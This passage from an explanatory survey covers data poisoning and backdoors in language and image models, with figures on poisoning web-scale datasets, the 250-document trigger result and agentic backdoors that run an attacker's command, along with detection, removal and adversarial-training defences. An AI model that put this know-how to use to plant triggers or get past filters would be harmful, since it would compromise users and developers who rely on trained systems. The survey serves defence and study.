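A training step on x adds a multiple of h(x) to the readout's weights for "frog". The frog score of any other picture z then rises in proportion to h(x) · h(z). The target's representation nearly equals h(x), so its frog score rises almost as much as x's. Another aeroplane whose representation has the same length but a cosine similarity of 0.3 with h(x) gets only 30% of the increase that x gets. The network can therefore misclassify the target while staying accurate on most other pictures.

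The collision has to happen in the network that the victim trains. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls the method reliable when the attacker knows that network, but describes differences between networks as an obstacle, so it fits the poison to several networks at once. Defenders can also look for the collision. The altered frogs lie among aeroplanes in the representation, so *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares each training example with its nearest neighbours.

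### Lowering quality in general

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has a harder task, because clean examples do push back. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. It rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share ε:

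relative rise in perplexity ≈ C · ε^a

The constants C and a depended on the model's size and training time. Estimating an average is a simple case of the same kind. If a share ε of the numbers is 10 units too high, the average shifts by 10ε and its squared error is 100ε². When 1% of the numbers are poisoned, the squared error is 0.01. Adding ten times as much clean data cuts the poisoned share to about 0.1% and the squared error to about 0.0001.

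Halder and colleagues proved that smooth problems generally give an exponent of 2, as in this example. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they tentatively attribute this to rare, extreme examples in the data. With any positive exponent, adding clean data reduces this kind of damage.

### Getting poison into web-scale data

Most early research assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked whether that was realistic. Image collections such as LAION-400M contain captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures later. If a site's domain registration lapses, whoever buys the domain can serve different pictures. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or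 of COYO-700M, a similar collection.

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of the collection. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, without changing the captions made a newly trained model give one chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. They poisoned no public data and found no evidence that anyone else had done so this way.

Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Maintainers of six data sets adopted the idea. But a strict check would reject every changed picture, including those with harmless changes. About five months after LAION-400M's release, 175 million of its roughly 408 million pictures had changed noticeably, and none of the changes the researchers sampled looked malicious.

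For text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them passed the usual filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

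At that rate, 250 poisoned documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section.

Some opponents of AI now openly publish poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the tools they use against programs that collect web pages. One service produces text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators found defects in 66.5% of the code samples they checked, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models, held 564 distinct documents from this service and two similar sites. These documents are a tiny share of the archive, and by the power law above, they should have almost no effect on a model's general quality.

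### The 250-document result

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how many poisoned documents it takes to train a model to respond to a trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which the trigger phrase preceded random tokens.

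Models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made the attack less efficient. They suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the attack's success rate.

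The planted behaviour in the main experiment was gibberish, which is easy to learn and does limited harm. The study did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic wrote in its own account that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

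### Later tests of harder behaviours

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed two of these gaps. They tried to plant an action, running an attacker's command on the user's computer, and then trained the models on clean data to be assistants that operate a computer. Each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The table gives the share of prompts on which a finished model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

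| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived clean training and was stronger in larger models, but it took far more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. By the study's figures, a share of 0.0005% is 2,500 documents, so 0.1% is about half a million. With only 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of text constant, so their results don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

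Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They planted a preference for one company or product over its competitor that needed no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in models with both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points of the increase remained in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. The results may differ because instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, where this preference appears, but has much less effect on how it responds to a trigger that is absent from the tuning data.

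### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

Dilution works against general damage, but it did not work against the gibberish trigger. Clean data can sometimes even make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then gave it 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the patch as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

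Without the clean pictures, the network could fit the poisoned pictures by learning to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, without using the patch. The clean pictures ruled this out. The trigger almost always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4 with or without the clean pictures, so their main effect was to make it work on digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

The effect was larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues had a model write lists of numbers under an instruction to answer in German, always for a user called Michael. Such lists can carry a hidden signal to another copy of the same model. A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on those plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users gave German answers to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect,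 and neither did adding unrelated instructions instead of the ordinary lists.

They explain this with a regression model in which the learned strength of the trigger is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n + c/(a + qm)]

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q the similarity of the clean examples to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and n = 5,000, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the good fit does not test the model.

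| Planted effect | Change in clean data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | over 20 times as much, with larger models | about the same |
| Obeying harmful requests after a trigger | from 1,000 to 100,000 examples | about the same |
| German after a name | from none to 100,000 examples | from 0% to 72.0% |
| Worse predictions in general | smaller poisoned share | less damage |

Diluting poisoned data with clean data stops some triggers. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to produce a trigger that makes a model comply with any harmful request. Their own German backdoor also weakened when batches averaged less than one poisoned example. Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence against triggers, particularly when that data resembles the poison in everything except the trigger.

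### Finding and removing planted features

Standard tests reveal little. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%.

Filtering the training data has worked poorly when the poisoned examples read like normal text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three programs that flag unusual text and a language model that judges quality, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. Language models also did badly at spotting the errors studied in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92.

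*TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for captioned pictures, worked better when much of the data was poisoned. In one test with a quarter of the data poisoned, it removed every poisoned example, along with a third of the clean ones. But it can miss small amounts of poisoned data, and the 250-document result shows that a small amount may be enough to poison a model. Clarke and colleagues add that checking a batch of data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor that appears only when the batch is mixed with other data.

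Defenders can also search the trained model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that found prompts closely related to a hidden trigger without setting it off, which would give an investigator a strong lead. How well other detectors work depends on the kind of backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detector designed for triggers that disable safety training did poorly on triggers stored in the table that converts tokens into numbers.

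*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) shows why a planted feature can be hard to detect. In the model it studied, developers had planted a harmless trigger for switching from English to French. Early layers combined the trigger's tokens into one signal, which then passed through the middle layers in a direction perpendicular to the one that normally separates the languages. Probes trained to recognise the language still detected English until late in the network.

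In Souly and colleagues' tests, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, and the speed depended on how they had planted it. Other methods aim to remove backdoors directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits a model's weights, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. For models that act on a computer, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which works even when the trigger is unknown.

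### Poisoning a model with fixed features

An attacker can also poison a classifier that uses hand-designed features. Halder and colleagues cite 2012 work on poisoning support vector machines, which predate deep learning. Poisoning changes such a classifier's weights but not the definitions of its features. HOG computes the same 3,780 numbers for a given picture however many poisoned pictures the training set contains, so a trigger can work only if it changes some of those numbers.

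Many small marks would work as a trigger. For example, a copyright mark made a SIFT-based classifier label a picture of a sports car as a horse. The mark worked just like a trigger, although nobody had planted it in the training data on purpose.

Fixed features may still make dilution more effective. In the bird example, clean pictures never lowered w because none of them contained the mark. A patch of edges changes HOG numbers that ordinary pictures also change, so clean examples would move the weights back. A designed feature that is zero in almost every clean example would not give this protection. This argument follows from the training rule, but confirming it would take an experiment with the same poison on both kinds of system.

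A model with fixed features is easier to repair. Cylance could remove the features that were easiest to tamper with because its engineers had a list of them. A deep network has no such list, so engineers have to find a planted feature before they can remove it.

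## Training networks to learn robust features

Because engineers can't remove fragile features from a deep network by hand, they can instead change the loss so that those features no longer help to lower it. Adversarial training does this by training the network on inputs altered by an attack, and is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers.

### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the worst allowed change to each example:

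minimise over θ: E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

As before, Δ(x) is the set of changes within the budget. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Mądry and colleagues established this recipe in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a recent version on CIFAR-10. One pass goes roughly like this:

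1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels and give each picture a random change within the budget of 8/255.
2. Run ten steps of PGD with the weights fixed, moving every pixel value by 2/255 at each step.
3. Keep the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted network afresh, since the old perturbations were fitted to the old weights.

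A linear classifier shows what this does to features, because its worst change has a simple formula. With labels of +1 and −1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can reduce the score in favour of the correct label to

y · (w · x) − ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

In the task with one coarse measurement and a thousand faint ones, suppose an attack can change each measurement by up to 0.2. A positive weight w on a faint measurement adds 0.1w to the score on average, but the attack subtracts 0.2w. Adversarial training therefore moves the faint measurements' weights to zero and keeps only the coarse measurement, with a weight of about 2.1. The resulting classifier is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. Elimadi's toy networks dropped their weak features similarly.

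With a budget of 0.05, adversarial training would keep the faint measurements, so the features that survive depend on the budget.

### The current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes one needing no gradients. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 186 robust models in July 2026. These were the leaders:

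| Pictures | Budget | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the list may be missing better ones published elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same L∞ budget, but under a weaker attack. Robust accuracy has risen a lot since then, but the best listed model still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attack, on one of the easiest benchmarks.

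The leading CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, and training it took a great deal of data and computation. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used an image generator to produce 300 million more. They trained the network on 500 million samples in all, with one real picture for every seven generated ones, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. On ImageNet, by contrast, 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional training data.

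The final improvement that set the record came from modifying the network after training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) computed the mean and standard deviation of each channel (the outputs of one filter) over the training set, and replaced every value close to the mean with the mean itself. With a mean of 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.05, values between 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.5 and the rest stay the same. They reason that adversarial training shrinks non-robust features without removing them, and that small variations around the mean carry little information for the network but can be exploited by an attacker.

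This raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of normal accuracy. But the operation makes the gradient zero for every value it replaces, so some of the gain could come from making attacks harder to find. AutoAttack partly guards against this because it includes a gradient-free attack.

### How far could scaling go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures each, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated pictures of perfect quality it is

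loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The formula showed that earlier record-holding networks were too large for their data. With the same amount of computation, a network of 79 million parameters beat the previous leader, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point.

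The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from training runs around a billion times smaller, and a better training method would change it. Still, solving the problem by scaling the 2024 methods looks impractical.

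The predicted ceiling is about 90% rather than 100%, probably because attacks can change what a picture shows. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions, and by their answers 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling.

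Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. The estimate for people relies on a small sample of three graders from the team, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them, since these attacks targeted the network. Still, some of the network's recorded failures are on pictures whose labels were no longer correct.

### The price in accuracy and computation

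Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture. On average, the robust models' normal accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at the L∞ budget, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. With the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, it was 4.0 points lower. These figures are rough because they combine training recipes from several years and because many of the ordinary models' accuracies come from published work.

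The loss in normal accuracy has been shrinking. The average for robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, partly because of better architectures. But the leading robust model is still 12.2 points below the best ordinary model of any kind.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that robustness trades off against accuracy in a toy task, but the trade-off need not be as severe for photographs. People can still recognize what most attacked photographs show, so most of the loss in accuracy should be avoidable in principle, though nobody yet knows how to avoid it.

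Developers can adjust the balance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with a loss called TRADES, which has two parts:

loss on the normal picture + β · (difference between the answers for the normal and the attacked picture)

A larger β puts more weight on stable answers and less on correct ones. They used β = 5.

With the ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the total computation by 8% to 25% by starting with ordinary training and adding the attacks later.

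Larger models seem to learn from attacks more efficiently. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how many adversarial examples language models trained to detect spam need before a strong gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. That number fell as N^−0.42, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many. Each round of training takes more compute in a larger model, but the total compute for the defence fell as a share of pretraining compute. The quality of the attack used in training mattered more than model size, since no model trained only against random tokens reached the 10% goal.

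### Protection against other changes

Adversarial training lowers the loss for the changes in Δ(x) but does not guarantee a low loss for other changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case across all attacks and strengths, the models did worse than random guessing. Similarly, Go programs that learned to beat one attacker lost to the next.

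Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on a mixture of normal photographs and photographs masked by semi-transparent patterns of coloured geometric shapes. The networks became robust to masks with a different arrangement of shapes but not to masks in new colours, apparently because they had learned to discount masks of particular colours. The six people tested in the study scored above 93% even on the most heavily masked pictures.

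### Defences that failed under stronger tests

Many proposed defences worked only against weak attacks. *Auto-ART* recounts that when the designers of AutoAttack retested more than 50 defended models, they often found that the reported robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points too high.

A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues found a similar problem with flat scores in malware detectors.

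A recent example, "Ensemble everything everywhere", adds noise to a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. Its reported robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the defence's randomness and averaging masked the gradients. Attacks adapted to the defence lowered the figures to 11% and 14%. In an earlier version of their paper, a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

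RobustBench restricts the kinds of defence it accepts and invites people to submit stronger attacks on individual models. It aims to list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

### What robust networks respond to

Adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision in some ways. For example, the robustified pictures of Ilyas and colleagues looked like the pictures whose representations they copied. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 unclear pictures are also consistent with this, since the attack on a robust network sometimes succeeded only by changing what a person would see.

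Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined all the pictures that a network would confidently assign to a class, not only real ones. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave the class a probability above 0.9. After collecting many such pictures, they estimated how many independent directions the pictures vary in:

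dimension = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the dimension is 10. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a dimension of about 10 by this measure. The pictures that an ordinary network accepted had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and they looked like noise. Because the accepted pictures vary along almost every direction, a small step from nearly any photograph can reach some of them.

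Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust had dimensions of about 250. Pictures made from a network with 43% robust accuracy were unrecognisable. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, but mostly noise for its other classes.

The comparison may favour robust networks. They typically give real pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%, so the cut-off of 0.9 selects pictures that are unusually typical of a class for them. Ordinary networks often give real pictures over 95%, so the cut-off does not have this effect for them. This difference in confidence could explain part of the fall in dimension, but it is harder to explain the recognisable animals this way.

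In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched an image generator for pictures on which two of four leading robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

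On every picture the two classifiers give opposite answers, so a person's label always matches exactly one of them, and the average agreement across the four classifiers has to be 50%. The near-50% figures are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. They do show that none of the four is much closer to human judgment than the others, because people would have agreed with such a classifier in most of its disagreements.

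A better measure comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also cite earlier work that compared robust networks with ordinary ones and found that people tended to agree with the robust network. Adversarial training evidently brings a network's categories closer to people's, but a wide gap remains.

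### Robust encoders in multimodal models

A robust image encoder can protect every system that uses its representation. Malik, Naseer and Khan tested this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) with LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through an encoder. They compared the ordinary CLIP encoder with a robust one of the same size, adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of pictures and captions. In some runs they also adversarially trained the parts of LLaVA that come after the encoder.

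The table gives average results under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a description matches those written by people, and higher is better.

| Encoder | Later parts adversarially trained | Captions, normal | Captions, attacked | Questions, normal | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
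| Ordinary CLIP | yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Robust | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With the ordinary encoder, adversarial training of the later parts made the model much worse on normal pictures and no better under attack. This is expected if an attacker can change a picture's representation to almost anything, because the language model, however it is trained, cannot tell a cat from a truck if it receives the same list of numbers for both. Adversarial training of the later parts helped only with an encoder that took away most of the attacker's control over the representation.

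The robust encoder lost little performance on normal pictures, but under attack the model performed at about half its normal level. The training method also mattered. An encoder adversarially trained only to classify ImageNet pictures gave a caption score of 7.3 under attack. Another method, which makes CLIP robust while keeping its representation close to the original, gave 13.0. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits how robust an encoder can become.

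Adding random noise to each picture before it reached the ordinary encoder raised performance under attack from near zero to levels comparable with the robust models, even when the attacker prepared for noise. The protection failed against an attacker who knew everything about the defence and adapted to it.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over altered copies that Giri and colleagues applied to malware, turns noise into a defence with a proof. According to *Auto-ART*, Cohen and colleagues established the method for L2 budgets. If the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, then no change with an L2 length below

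R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25, a class that wins 99% of the votes is safe from any change shorter than 0.58, and one that wins 60% is safe only up to 0.06.

The formula is easiest to understand for a classifier with a flat boundary, where the share of noisy copies that land on the correct side determines the input's distance from the boundary, in units of σ. The proof shows that no boundary of another shape with the same share of votes can be closer.

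Unlike robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack, this guarantee still holds if someone invents a better attack. It covers only whether the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error and makes every prediction slow.

The method cannot cover large changes to a picture. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74. Covering this change with 99% of the votes would require noise with a σ of about 0.75, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, and that would hide most of the picture.

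### A preference to add, or a by-product of scale?

If Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial examples are a human-centric phenomenon, then robustness is a human preference that developers have to add through the training loss. But perhaps networks rely on fragile features because they are too small or were trained on too few images. If so, larger models and more data would remove the problem.

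Zimmerli and colleagues provide the best evidence that scale improves robustness. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on pictures altered by visible changes such as masks, blur, noise and artistic styles. The failure rate, which is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model got wrong after the change, fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. Their fitted line gives a failure rate of about 36% for the smallest collection and 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 points, but larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects overlap.

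How the data was selected seemed to matter more than how much of it there was. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%. Two models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

But none of these changes used the gradient of the model under test. Tests with them measure something close to fragility without an attacker, and seeing more kinds of picture plausibly helps with that. Scale alone has achieved little against small changes chosen to do harm. CLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures, yet its scores under attack in LLaVA were close to zero. Salvatore and colleagues found that the pictures CLIP accepts as "a photo of a bedroom" vary in over 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions. The figure was about the same for a string of random letters.

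More computation at the time of answering doesn't by itself make a model robust either. Yuan and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning when they attacked closed models through images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) also found that extra computation can improve results on normal data without improving them on attacked data. The extra computation helped considerably when training had prepared the model to apply security instructions to attacked inputs.

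The evidence favours the view that networks resist small adversarial changes only if developers add robustness to the training objective. Scale still matters once the objective includes it. Bartoldson and colleagues reached their record with more data and computation, and the encoder that worked best in LLaVA had combined adversarial training with web-scale data.

However, the preference that developers add only roughly matches the human one. People want a network to ignore any change that leaves the object recognisable, but an L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes coloured masks and stickers and includes some changes that turn one animal into another. Training against a better description of harmless changes might narrow the gap with human vision, though someone would first have to write that description or collect examples of such changes.
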